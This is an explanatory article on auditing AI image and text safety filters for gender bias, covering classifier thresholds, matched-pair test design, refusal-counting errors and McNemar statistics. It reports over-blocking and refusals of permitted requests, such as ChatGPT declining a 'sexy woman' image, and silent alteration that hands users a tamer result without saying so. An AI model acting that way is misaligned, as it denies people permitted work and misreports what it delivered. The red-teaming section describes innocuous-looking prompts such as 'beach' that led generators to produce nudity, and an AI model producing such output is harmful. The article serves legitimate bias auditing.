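# Do AI safety filters and refusals treat men and women differently? How to test it and what tests have found

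## What do safety filters and refusals decide, and how can gender enter?

Companies that offer AI text and image generators set policies on what these systems may produce, and enforce them with automatic filters and by training the models to refuse certain requests. In March 2025, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT drew a "sexy man" but refused to draw a "sexy woman", the Indian broadcaster NDTV (2025) reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a bug and promised to fix it.

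Altman did not say in his reply which part of the system was at fault, and several parts could have caused the refusal. One is a safety classifier, a model that scores a prompt, text or image for content that a policy restricts. Another is the chat model, which can decline all or part of a request. Strictly speaking, "refusal" means the chat model's decision to decline. Both can make two kinds of error. Over-blocking means blocking or refusing content that the policy allows, which Altman said had happened. Under-protection means letting through content that the policy forbids. Either error may affect men and women differently, so an audit that counts only refusals will miss under-protection.

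### The layers between a request and an image

DALL·E 3, the image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2023, is a well-documented historical example. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists the safeguards one by one. A request such as "a woman relaxing on a beach" met them roughly in this order:

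1. Prompt classifiers scored the messages between the user and ChatGPT, and a message that appeared to violate the policy led to a refusal. Blocklists, which are plain lists of forbidden terms, worked alongside them.
2. The chat model could itself decline to write a prompt for the image generator.
3. If it did not decline, it rewrote the request into a more detailed prompt. The rewriting took out the names of public figures and could add details about the people in the picture, including their gender.
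4. The image model drew the picture. OpenAI had filtered the most explicit images out of its training data, and women made up a disproportionate share of the sexual images that such filters caught.
5. An output classifier scored the finished picture for sexual content and could block it before the user saw it.

Gender can enter at any of these points, sometimes even when every filter works as intended. In early tests, DALL·E 3 occasionally drew suggestive pictures from harmless prompts, such as a request for the face of someone called Sarah, open-mouthed with shock. OpenAI found this tendency across genders but most clearly in pictures of women. If the output classifier correctly blocks such a picture, the user gets nothing because of a flaw in the image model. OpenAI responded by rerunning the prompt while steering the image model away from whatever had triggered the classifier. On a set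 of prompts chosen to provoke the problem, the launch version produced such pictures 0.7% of the time.

Since then OpenAI has given much of this work to models that reason about the policy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a language model that checks each request before generation and a "safety reasoning model" that checks both everything going into the generator and the finished picture. (OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now also has a card for version 2.6.) The company tested version 2.5 with prompts meant to produce forbidden images. For sexual content, the Sunburst model produced a harmless picture in 10.4% of cases, the filters blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% would have reached the user. For hateful content, the model produced a harmless picture in 87.7% of cases and the filters blocked 11.9%. The outcome therefore depends far more on the filters for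 sexual content, where one would also most expect men's and women's bodies to be treated differently. OpenAI's published results for version 2.5 include no over-blocking rate and no breakdown by gender.

A system can also change a request instead of refusing it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the company trained the model to turn unsafe requests into safe ones in the "thinking" mode of an earlier version, where the model reasons before it draws. The user then receives a tamer picture than they requested, which an audit that records only "image" or "no image" would count as full compliance.

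### What an outsider can see

Someone outside the company sees little of this. An outside auditor can send inputs and read outputs, but cannot inspect the model or its training data. The usual term for this is "black-box access", which Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) use in *Lost in Moderation*, an audit of five commercial text filters.

Software developers who build on OpenAI's current image models learn slightly more about why a request was blocked than ordinary users do. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the error message may show whether the block came at the input or the output stage, and a broad category such as "sexual" or "violence". It does not include the classifier's internal labels or scores, and OpenAI advises most developers to show their own users a generic message. Developers can also choose between the default filter and a less restrictive one, so two apps that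 use the same image model may treat the same prompt differently.

*Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study of queer artists' experience with image generators, looked for words associated with rejection by DALL·E 3. "Female" was among the 40 features most associated with rejected prompts, while "male" was associated with accepted ones. The researchers warn against treating this as a comprehensive audit. The prompts containing "female" may have differed in other ways, such as asking for more nudity. The researchers also describe DALL·E 3's moderation as stochastic, meaning that the same prompt can pass on one attempt and fail on the next by chance. A single pair of screenshots, like the pair that Altman answered, cannot rule out chance or identify the layer responsible.

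### How a score becomes a decision

Some classifiers are more open. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), developers can use its moderation model for free, and the model returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of the policy. The system flags content as forbidden when its score is above a threshold.

Suppose a classifier gives each image a raciness score, an estimate from 0 to 1 of how sexually suggestive it is. A beach photograph of a woman scores 0.55, and a closely matching photograph of a man scores 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the system blocks the woman's photograph and shows the man's. With a threshold of 0.7 it shows both, and with 0.4 it blocks both. The woman's photograph scores higher in all three cases, but a user would notice a difference only at 0.5.

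People choose these thresholds, often by trial. To train DALL·E 3's output classifier, OpenAI needed many reliably labeled pictures, and it cleaned up its existing labels using a Microsoft tool that scores images for raciness. OpenAI found the tool's own yes-or-no verdicts unreliable for this, so it ranked the pictures by score, had people check a sample of 1,024, and set its own threshold based on what they found. If Microsoft's tool scored pictures of women higher than similar pictures of men, some of that bias could have passed into OpenAI's classifier through the labels.

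Two rates describe how well the decisions fit the policy. The false positive rate is the share of allowed items that the system blocks. The miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of forbidden items that it lets through. Here are invented counts for 300 pictures of women and 300 of men:

| Subject | Allowed and blocked | Allowed and shown | Forbidden and blocked | Forbidden and shown |
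|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30 | 170 | 88 | 12 |
| Men | 10 | 190 | 94 | 6 |

For women the false positive rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%, and the miss rate is 12 out of 100, or 12%. For men the rates are 5% and 6%. To calculate these rates, somebody must first decide which pictures the policy allows, and people can disagree about that too.

The number of forbidden images that get through depends on how often the generator makes them as well as on the filters' miss rate. In its tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI generated 3,112 images from hostile prompts in the ordinary mode, and an automated grader judged that 685 of them broke the policy. The image filter caught 598 of these and the prompt filter 529. Together they caught 658 and missed 27, or 3.9%. In thinking mode the filters missed 58 of 464 forbidden images, or 12.5%. But those 464 came from 6,944 attempts, so the share of all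 attempts that ended in an uncaught forbidden image was almost the same in both modes, about 0.8% in thinking mode and 0.9% in the ordinary mode. If a generator draws forbidden pictures of women more often than of men, a filter that misses the same share of each will still let more pictures of women through.

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective API, a text filter by Google's sister company Jigsaw, flagged just 1.2% of the harmless texts in a dataset of mostly indirect hate speech but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Its scores still separated hateful from harmless texts fairly well on a measure that covers all possible thresholds, so a lower threshold would probably have caught many more of the hateful texts.

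Adding a safety layer involves a similar trade-off. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports results for the image generator behind the "sexy woman" case, with and without the chat model's refusals. On prompts from testers who were trying to break the safeguards, the refusals raised the share of results free of unsafe output from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the share free of over-refusal from 94.1% to 85.6%. For erotic content, the first share rose from 97.1% to 97.9% and the second fell from 91.2% to 88.4%. On prompts that resembled everyday use, the share free of over-refusal fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%.

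Developers sometimes accept one kind of error on purpose. OpenAI tuned a classifier for uploaded photographs to classify people as children when their age was in doubt. It recognised 97% of the children in a test set but only 77.6% of the adults, and OpenAI acknowledged that it might mistake younger-looking adults for children.

A better classifier can partly avoid the trade-off. When OpenAI cleaned the training labels for DALL·E 3's output classifier, the false positive rate on one test set fell from 16.9% to 9.6%, while the share of racy images it caught barely changed (87.6% before and 87.4% after).

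### The subject, the requester and the written rule

The ChatGPT case was about the subject, the person depicted in an image or written about in a text. To test whether the subject's gender has an effect, a tester can change only "woman" to "man" in the request.

Gender can enter through the requester, the person who asks. A test for this keeps the request fixed, including its subject, and changes only the information the system has or infers about the user. For example, a woman and a man might get different answers when each asks for a picture of a man in swimming trunks. This can happen only if the system has some information about the user. A chat model that processes the whole conversation may have plenty, but a classifier that receives only a finished picture has none. Developers do adjust safeguards to the requester in at least one respect, since OpenAI applies stricter limits to users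 it believes are under 18.

A written policy may itself mention gender. OpenAI's categories for its moderation model define "hate" as content that promotes hate based on gender, among other traits, which protects men and women alike. The definition of "sexual", content meant to arouse sexual excitement, does not mention gender. A rule could also treat the sexes differently, for example by forbidding bare female chests and allowing bare male ones. A system that follows such a rule will produce different results for men and women by design, so any objection should be to the rule itself. If the rule does not mention gender and the content is otherwise the same, a consistent difference suggests that something went wrong in applying the rule.

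### When one group suffers both errors

A filter can block more of one group's harmless content and also protect that group less from harmful content. In the invented table above, the filter does worse for women in both columns of errors. No single threshold for women would fix both problems, because a higher one would let more forbidden pictures through and a lower one would block more of the allowed ones.

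Hartmann and colleagues found this pattern in an audit of text filters from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. In 2024, they sent the filters about five million queries and compared how they handled hate speech against eight groups. For LGBTQIA+ people, whom the audit defines by sexual orientation as well as gender identity, the filters tended both to block harmless content and to miss indirect hate speech.

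Both errors seem to occur because the filters relied heavily on words that name a group. When the researchers replaced a term for the majority with "gay" in a sentence, the hate score rose by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. So neutral descriptions, replies to hate speech and slurs that a group had reclaimed could all set off the filters. A hateful sentence that avoided the expected words could go undetected, and friendly-sounding words such as "lucky" or "health" lowered the score further.

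OpenAI acknowledges that its own moderation model may rely on demographic words in this way. To counter this, it added artificial training sentences of the form "[subject] is selfish". It labeled a sentence hateful if the subject was a demographic group and safe if the subject was an object, such as a black blanket, so the model had to learn from the combination of words.

In the audit, Hartmann and colleagues found that moderation was more accurate for content about women than for content about any of the other seven groups. Adding a word for women to a sentence generally raised its hate score only slightly.

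## How do you build a fair comparison between men and women?

A comparison between men and women is fair only if the test items are otherwise alike. The queer artists' DALL·E 3 prompts differed in other ways too, so the link between "female" and rejection was hard to interpret. The usual remedy is to use matched pairs, in which the two test items differ, as far as possible, only in gender. If a system blocks the woman's item and passes the man's across many different pairs, gender is the most likely reason.

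Auditors can get such items in four main ways. They can collect existing photographs, swap the gender word in a written template, edit or generate images so that only gender changes, or take new photographs of consenting people. All of these vary the subject's gender. To vary the requester's gender, auditors need a persona prompt, such as a line stating that the user is a woman.

### Existing photographs

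The easiest material to get is photographs that already have gender labels, such as web photographs with PHASE labels for each person's apparent gender, age and skin tone. They show real people in the kinds of pictures a filter is likely to process. But nobody matched the clothes, poses or settings between men and women. If the women wear swimwear more often than the men do, a higher average raciness score for women may reflect only that difference in clothing.

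One way around this is to use photos in which men and women already dress and pose alike. Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, used the official portraits of members of the 115th US Congress. The members all have the same job, and their portraits show them in business clothes, looking at the camera, usually against a plain background. The researchers ran the portraits through Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels what it detects in an image, and adjusted the results for age, race and party. Portraits of women got about three times as many labels for physical traits as portraits of men (5.3 per picture against 1.8), while portraits of men got more labels for occupations (4.7 against 3). Services from Amazon and Microsoft also gave men and women stereotyped labels.

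Google's labels were mostly correct, but the service was biased in which correct labels it returned. The researchers therefore set the standard that a label should appear equally often for men and women in pictures with the same content. Google gave the label "hairstyle" to more than half of the women and hardly any of the men. The researchers found that women were only about 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair, which cannot explain such a large gap.

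The portraits also helped the researchers interpret a much messier set of 198,170 images that the same politicians had posted on Twitter. Google labeled about 5% of the women's images "girl", compared with 1.5% of the men's. It had also applied that label to adult women in the official portraits, so many of the women's Twitter images labeled "girl" may have shown the politicians themselves, and the gap doesn't establish that congresswomen post more pictures of girls.

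Even these portraits do not match perfectly, since no congressman had long hair and no congresswoman wore a necktie. Some content is also hard to count. Google labeled more than 90% of the women and fewer than 25% of the men as smiling, whereas the researchers counted 91% of the women and 86% of the men. They still advised against using this label because so many expressions were borderline, and "sexually suggestive" is surely no easier to judge. Official portraits are also all harmless, so an audit of safety filters could use them to detect over-blocking but not under-protection.

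### Templates with the gender word swapped

A template is a sentence with a gap, such as "a ___ at the beach in swimwear", which the tester fills first with "man" and then with "woman". For a filter that reads only text, this is about as close a match as possible, because the two inputs differ by one word. Hartmann and colleagues tested text filters by swapping group names this way. But if the policy has a separate rule for women's bare chests, "a topless man" and "a topless woman" are not equivalent requests, so the tester should work out what the policy says about each item before looking at any results.

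When only the gender word in a request to an image generator is swapped, the requests match but the pictures can still differ. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) measured how much they differ. They asked four image generators for a realistic photograph of a man working in each of 20 occupations, and then for one of a woman in the same occupation. Both requests in a pair used the same seed, a number that sets the random noise from which the picture starts, so only the gender word could cause a difference.

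A vision-language model, which takes in images and answers in text, then described the pose, gaze, framing and clothing in every picture. The researchers told it to call the subject "the person" and never to infer gender. They also fixed their list of features before comparing men with women, so they could not choose features after seeing which ones differed.

In all four generators, the men were more often doing the job and the women were more often idle or posing. Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator, by 1.8 to 9.1 years on average depending on the generator. For any one feature, the gap is the share of women's pictures that show it minus the share of men's. To find out how much of a gap comes from the occupation, the researchers also generated plain portraits of "a man" and "a woman" and subtracted:

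*gap added by the occupation = gap with the occupation named − gap in plain portraits*

The gap between men and women in posing appeared only when the prompt named an occupation, not in plain portraits. Bare shoulders were about 60 percentage points more common among women in plain portraits, but that gap disappeared when the subjects wore work clothes. An auditor could measure the effect of adding "at the beach" to a prompt in the same way, by subtracting the gap in plain portraits from the gap in beach images.

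Some services do not let the tester set the seed. The pictures will then also differ by chance, so the tester needs many pictures per prompt and a statistical test.

### Images edited or generated to change only gender

To test an image classifier on its own, an auditor can make the pictures first and check them before the classifier scores them. In *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) generated sets of images that show the same occupation but differ in traits such as gender and race. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which internally maps each word in the prompt to part of the image, and reused that map from one picture to the next. Pictures of a construction worker can then show different people with roughly the same pose and background.

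Generated images miss the request often enough to need heavy filtering. The researchers generated about 5.4 million images and kept 170,832. Each image had to fit its caption and resemble the others in its set, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, had to recognise the intended traits in enough of the set. A manual check of 1,200 images taken before the CLIP step found that 90.8% were correct. After that step, 97.5% were correct. Failures were more common for women, with 2.2% of the images failing to show a requested woman and 0.8% failing to show a requested man. For Middle Eastern subjects, the generator failed to produce the woman 12% of the time and never failed to produce the man.

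Filtering can introduce its own bias. Howard and colleagues ran an NSFW classifier over the images and dropped between 0.9% and 2.7% of the remaining sets. This was sensible for studying bias in image search, but it would be a problem for anyone who reused the images to audit a safety filter, because the missing sets may include the pictures that such filters misclassify. If the NSFW classifier wrongly flagged women more often than men, some of the harmless pictures that would show this are gone. The CLIP step probably also favours people whose gender is obvious at a glance.

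Testers can also edit a real photograph. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), five annotators compared each original with its edited version and judged whether the intended trait had changed and the others had stayed the same. They worked from a list of ten facial attributes related to sex, and their guidelines also covered makeup. Drawing up such a list takes judgement. Makeup, for example, can count as part of looking like a woman or as a separate difference to remove, and a tester who removes everything associated with women will have no change left to test.

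### Photographs of consenting people

Staged photographs give the most control. A photographer can put adult men and women in the same spot, pose and light, at the same distance from the camera. Their faces and builds will still differ, so the set needs many men and many women. Otherwise the effect of one unusually photogenic person could look like a gender difference.

The best-documented recent collection of photographs taken with consent is Sony's FHIBE, which Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) describe in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. It holds 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants sent in unstaged pictures of themselves. Sony wanted natural variety, so it recorded pose, clothing and camera distance instead of fixing them. An auditor can use these records to select comparable photographs or adjust for the differences.

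Recording traits other than gender can change how one explains a gap between men and women. Face detectors found people with she/her pronouns more reliably than people with he/him pronouns. For one detector, lack of visible hair was a significant factor, and among the men this often meant baldness. Without a record of hair, the gap would have looked like a response to gender alone.

Collecting the images for FHIBE cost nearly $308,500, plus about $450,000 in fixed costs for checks, legal work and a data platform. Sony collected 28,703 images to end up with 10,318. Its reviewers also screened them for objectionable content such as explicit nudity, so FHIBE is little use for measuring how much forbidden sexual content a filter misses. Testers could use a staged set for this only if adults agreed to pose for sexual photographs and to let others use them as test material.

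### One pair in detail: a man and a woman at the beach in swimwear

Suppose a tester sends an image generator two prompts, "a man at the beach in swimwear" and "a woman at the beach in swimwear", and a classifier blocks only the woman's picture. The prompts match, but the pictures may differ in several ways that affect a raciness score:

| Feature | How the pictures might differ | How to hold it fixed |
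|---|---|---|
| Clothing | He wears knee-length trunks, she wears a bikini | Name the same garment for both, such as a full-length wetsuit |
| Pose | He walks along the water, she poses for the camera | Ask for one simple pose, such as standing upright with arms at the sides |
| Framing | He is a small figure in a wide view, she fills the frame | Ask for the same type of shot and crop both pictures alike |
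| Apparent age | He looks 40, she looks 22 | State the same adult age, then have people estimate it from the pictures |

A difference in apparent age can distort the comparison. When someone's age is unclear, a filter may treat an adult as a child, as OpenAI's does for uploaded photographs. If the woman looks much younger than the man, a rule that protects children could block her picture, and a tester might mistake this for a stricter standard for women's bodies.

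Clothing is the hardest feature to match, because "the same clothing" can mean several things. Comparing a man and a woman in identical wetsuits tests whether the classifier reacts to the person being a woman, but few holiday pictures look like that. Pictures of a man in trunks and a woman in a one-piece swimsuit are more typical, but the clothes cover different parts of the body. If both wear only trunks, they show the same amount of skin, but the policy may treat them differently. These comparisons answer different questions, so an auditor should report their results separately and not average them.

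Writing the details into the prompt may not be enough. When Chakraborty and colleagues added a general instruction to their prompts, it removed only 14 to 18% of the gap that the occupations had added. They had more success by changing how the generator builds the picture. These generators start from noise and remove it in steps, and most of the layout is settled in the first 10 to 25% of them. For the early steps, the researchers had the generator follow the average of its predictions for "man" and "woman":

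*early prediction = ½ × (prediction for "man") + ½ × (prediction for "woman")*

For the remaining steps it followed only the requested gender. This cut the overall gap in pose, gaze, framing and objects by 79 to 97%, and at least 95% of the pictures still showed the requested gender. The gap fell by only 13 to 28% for clothing and expression, and by 29 to 40% for apparent age. So the method would help with two rows of the table, but most of the gap in the other two would remain. It also requires control over the generator's inner steps. Users of a closed service don't have that control, but they can still use pictures made this way to test the service's classifier.

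Whether to hold these features fixed depends on which part of the system is being tested. For a test of the classifier, the pictures should match. For a test of the whole system, the tester should send the two plain prompts and accept whatever comes back, because a user who asks for a woman at the beach and gets nothing is equally badly served whichever part is at fault. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) noted recurrent bare skin in generated pictures of women and used an NSFW detector on the pictures to compare men and women. If pictures of women are flagged more often in such a test, the cause could be the generator, the detector or both.

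Even with careful matching, a result can depend on which photographs are used. Zogmaister, Durante and colleagues (2020) showed this for human perception in *Measuring objectification through the Body Inversion Paradigm*. An earlier study had reported that turning a photograph upside down makes scantily dressed men, but not scantily dressed women, harder to recognise, and had taken this as evidence that people perceive such women as objects. With the original 48 photographs, Zogmaister and colleagues also found a stronger effect for men. The difference between the sexes disappeared when they repeated the test with 24 new photographs. These showed models in swimwear or underwear, all looking at the camera on a white background, with equally symmetrical poses for men and women.

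Pose didn't explain the difference in the original set, even though the women in those photographs stood much less symmetrically than the men. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for pose statistically, so something else about the pictures, or chance, must have produced it. An auditor who finds a gap in one set of beach pictures would do well to repeat the test with a set that someone else put together.

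### Who decides who counts as a woman?

In a template, the tester assigns the gender by choosing the word, but in a photograph, an observer usually assigns it based on how the person looks. This is called perceived gender. For the Twitter images, Schwemmer and colleagues paid at least three crowd workers per image to say whether they saw men, women or children. They considered this a poor measure of a person's identity but a good measure of the stereotypes about appearance that may influence the software. Perceived gender is therefore a reasonable label for testing a classifier that receives only the picture.

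Self-described gender comes from the person in the picture. For its FHIBE dataset, Sony asked participants for their pronouns, in six categories, partly because people tend to be more open about their pronouns than about their gender identity. A label based on appearance can differ from the person's own. When Xiang and colleagues used CLIP to classify the gender of people in FHIBE, it often misclassified those whose hair did not fit the stereotype, such as people with long hair and he/him pronouns.

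Automatic labels can also fail more often for one gender. Chakraborty and colleagues had a second AI model judge the apparent gender of the people in one generator's pictures. The second model labeled gender unclear in 13% of the pictures where a woman was requested, but only 1% of those where a man was. An auditor who threw out the unclear pictures would lose mostly pictures of women, probably those who looked least conventionally feminine.

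An audit with only two gender categories has to put non-binary people in one of them or leave them out. It also counts a transgender woman's picture among the men's if observers take her for a man. The rates for men and women could then be equal even if the filter treated transgender and non-binary people much worse, because a few cases barely change a large total. SocialCounterfactuals has only two gender terms, which Howard and colleagues attribute to limits in the data. More categories help only if each has enough items. When Xiang and colleagues divided FHIBE by pronoun, age group, ancestry and skin tone together, they got 1,234 groups with a median of nine images.

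Text templates can name transgender people, but replacing "woman" with "transgender woman" also adds a word for a minority. Hartmann and colleagues found that such words can trigger a filter by themselves. Adding a third version with "cisgender woman" (a woman who is not transgender) would help show whether any extra label has the same effect. Pictures are harder to use because a photograph may not show that someone is transgender, and a generated picture of "a transgender woman" may mostly reflect stereotypes in the generator's training data.

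### What red-teaming adds

Matched pairs cover only the situations the auditor thought of. Red-teaming, in which testers search for a system's failures, can find others. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Nibbler*, ran a public competition to find harmless-looking prompts that lead image generators to produce harmful pictures. In the first round, in 2023, participants saw up to 12 pictures per prompt from five models and submitted any harmful ones, which five trained raters then judged. Eighty-eight people submitted about 1,500 prompt-picture pairs, and at least three raters found sexually explicit content in 769 of them. Some prompts that produced nudity contained words such as "beach" and "ocean", so a test list of openly sexual requests would have missed them.

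We cannot use these numbers to estimate how often the models fail, because participants submitted the prompts that had worked. One participant made about 37% of the submissions. The organisers also saved the attempts that nobody submitted, but a failure rate calculated from all attempts would not be fair either, because participants earned points for success and adapted their prompts to what they had just seen.

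Any comparison by gender also needs the number of prompts tried for each. If a red team gets 80 nude pictures of women from 800 prompts and 20 of men from 200 prompts, its success rate is 10% for both. Adversarial Nibbler also looked only for harmful pictures that got through, so it can't be used to study refusals of harmless requests.

Some submissions may not contain errors. Participants marked 407 of theirs as showing stereotypes or bias, but at least three of the five raters agreed in only 3 of those cases. Someone has to check each submission against the written policy before it goes into an audit.

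Once it passes that check, an auditor can turn it into a set of matched pairs. Suppose a tester reports that an ordinary request for a picture of a woman by the ocean produced a nude. The auditor could proceed like this:

1. Write the same request for a man. Keep this plain pair for testing the whole system, and add a version that specifies age, clothing and pose.
2. Write similar pairs for scenes that nobody has tried yet, such as a lake, a swimming pool or the deck of a ferry, and a few for places where people rarely undress, such as a library.
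3. Record what the policy says about each possible result. Here it might forbid nudity and allow ordinary swimwear.
4. Fix the list, then run every request equally often for men and women and keep all the results, including refusals.
5. Leave the original request out of the final rates. The tester reported it because it had failed, so including it would exaggerate the problem for women.

The auditor can now count, separately for men and women, how often the system let nudity through and how often it blocked a harmless request. A different list of scenes might give different rates.

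## How do you measure the difference and tell it from chance?

Before counting anything, an auditor has to decide what each response counts as. Suppose a user asks for a picture of a woman at the beach in a bikini. The system can respond in at least five ways:

| Outcome | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Does what the user asked | Draws a woman in a bikini |
| Partial compliance | Does part of it, or a milder version, and says so | Draws her in a sundress and explains why |
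| Refusal | The chat model declines the whole request | Replies that it can't make this picture |
| Silent alteration | Changes the request without saying so | Draws her in a sundress with no comment |
| Blocked output | A filter withholds the result | Shows an error message after drawing |

An auditor who can't tell a refusal from a blocked output can count both as "no picture". Silent alteration is easy to miss, but matched pairs help reveal it. If the man appears in the trunks the user asked for but the woman appears in a dress, the system has treated them differently without refusing either request.

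Labeling text responses requires written rules for borderline cases. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) labeled 7,376 chatbot responses. It counted a reply made up only of caveats as a refusal, and a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance. If a model answered a harmless but vague request by asking what the user meant, the reply was labeled ambiguous.

### Errors in counting refusals

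The easiest way to find refusals in thousands of responses is keyword matching, which searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It misses refusals worded differently. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checked a common keyword list against human labels and found that it had missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. Keyword matching can also overcount refusals. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a pattern matcher found more refusals than human coders did in the same 200 responses.

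The alternative is a model judge, a language model that reads each response and labels it. A judge can recognise an indirect refusal, but its labels depend on how the auditor words its instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns that an equally valid rewording can reverse a study's conclusion. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty, were 53 to 70% too small when they ignored such choices. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025), an audit of chatbots, found that judges also tend to struggle with partial compliance. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), human coders also disagreed over replies that asked for clarification or offered partial help.

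For a comparison between men and women, it matters most whether the judge makes the same errors for both. The rate that a judge reports is:

*measured rate = true rate × share of refusals caught + (1 − true rate) × share of other responses wrongly called refusals*

Suppose a chatbot refuses 20% of requests about women and 20% of requests about men. The judge detects 95% of the refusals about women but only 80% of those about men, and it mislabels 2% of the other responses in each group as refusals. The measured refusal rates will be 20.6% for women and 17.6% for men, a false gap of 3 points. If the judge detected 80% of refusals in both groups, it could not create a false gap, but it would shrink a real gap of 5 points to 3.9.

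Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction that uses a sample of responses labeled by people:

*corrected rate = (measured rate − share wrongly called refusals) ÷ (share of refusals caught − share wrongly called refusals)*

With separate error rates for women and men, this gives the right answer of 20% for both. Pooling the two samples would put the share of refusals caught at 87.5% for everyone and widen the false gap from 3 points to 3.5. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared correction can even put the wrong model ahead with high confidence, as it did in a comparison of two models on biology questions. So human reviewers should check separate samples of responses about women and men. Replacing gender words with "the person" before the judge reads a response may also help.

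### Models that give a safe partial answer

Even a perfect count of refusals can miss a difference in treatment, because some models also give partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, August 2025) describes a change in OpenAI's safety training. OpenAI had previously trained models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The new method, used for GPT-5, trains the model to be as helpful as it can within the policy by choosing between a direct answer, a "safe completion" that gives only general or harmless information, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. During training, the model's reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, so a seriously unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is.

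One of OpenAI's test prompts asked for the exact electrical details needed to ignite a firework material from a distance. GPT-5 apologised and declined to give the figures, but pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. A keyword matcher would classify this response as a refusal because of the apology, while another coder might classify it as compliance because of the help, and neither label describes it well.

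Suppose a user asks for a love scene between two adults, once about a woman and once about a man, and the policy allows both. The model writes the man's scene in full but ends the woman's at the bedroom door. A yes/no count of refusals would show no gap, because the model refused neither request.

Yuan and colleagues graded safety and helpfulness separately. They marked each response as safe or unsafe under the policy. They scored helpfulness from 1 (no value, such as a bare refusal) to 4 (a full answer) and averaged it only over safe responses. An auditor can use these scales but should compare helpfulness only in pairs where both responses are safe. Otherwise the averages for women and men may come from different requests. Two yes/no rates are also worth reporting, one for no usable result at all and one for anything short of full compliance.

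### A worked example with 400 matched pairs

Suppose an auditor sends an image service 400 matched pairs of requests, all of which the policy allows, and records whether the service blocks each one:

| | Man's version allowed | Man's version blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Woman's version allowed** | 330 | 15 |
| **Woman's version blocked** | 35 | 20 |

The service blocked 35 + 20 = 55 of the women's versions, or 13.75%, and 15 + 20 = 35 of the men's, or 8.75%. The gap is 5 percentage points, and the question is whether a service that ignores gender could have produced it by chance.

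The standard tool for paired yes/no results is McNemar's test. It uses only the pairs with different results, because a pair in which the service allowed both versions or blocked both doesn't show which gender it treats more strictly. That leaves 50 pairs. If gender made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, and we would expect about 25 in each direction. The actual split was 35 to 15.

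In 50 coin tosses, the difference between heads and tails typically varies by about √50, or 7.07. The observed difference of 20 is 2.83 times as large. McNemar's test squares this ratio:

*(35 − 15)² ÷ (35 + 15) = 400 ÷ 50 = 8.0*

In a standard table (the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom), 8.0 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. If gender made no difference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen about once in 200 audits. The p-value is not the probability that gender makes no difference.

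Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The "exact" version was too cautious. When set to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it gave them in only 2% on average, so it also missed real differences. They recommend a modified version called mid-p, which is easy to calculate and whose false alarm rate never exceeded 5%. For the 400 pairs, the exact version gives p ≈ 0.007 and mid-p gives 0.005, so the choice hardly matters, but it can matter with fewer pairs or a weaker result.

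The p-value does not measure the size of the gap. If the same 35 and 15 pairs had come from an audit of 4,000 pairs, McNemar's test would still give 8.0, but the gap would be only half a percentage point. So the auditor also needs a range of plausible values for the gap, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a simple method based on the difference within each pair:

1. Score each pair +1 if the service blocked only the woman's version, −1 if it blocked only the man's, and 0 otherwise. The average is (35 − 15) ÷ 400 = 0.05, which is the 5-point gap.
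2. Work out how much the scores vary. Their standard deviation is √(50/400 − 0.05²) = 0.35.
3. Divide by the square root of the number of pairs to get the standard error, 0.35 ÷ √400 = 0.0175, or 1.75 points.
4. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction. This gives 5 ± 3.4 points, or about 1.6 to 8.4.

This is a 95% confidence interval. If the auditor repeated the test many times with new pairs, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true gap.

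An auditor who treated the 400 women's requests and the 400 men's as unrelated samples would get a standard error of 2.2 points, a p-value of about 0.025 and an interval of roughly 0.6 to 9.4. The evidence looks weaker because some scenes, perhaps a sauna, are likely to trigger the filter whoever is in them, and only a paired test removes that variation between scenes. Khorramrouz and Levy used an unpaired test although their groups shared the same prompt templates. Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's test to three or more versions of each request, such as "man", "woman" and "non-binary person". *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used it to compare refusals across five versions of the same prompts.

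### How many pairs are enough?

The number of pairs needed depends on the smallest gap that the auditor wants to detect and on how often the two versions get different results. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, a good approximation is:

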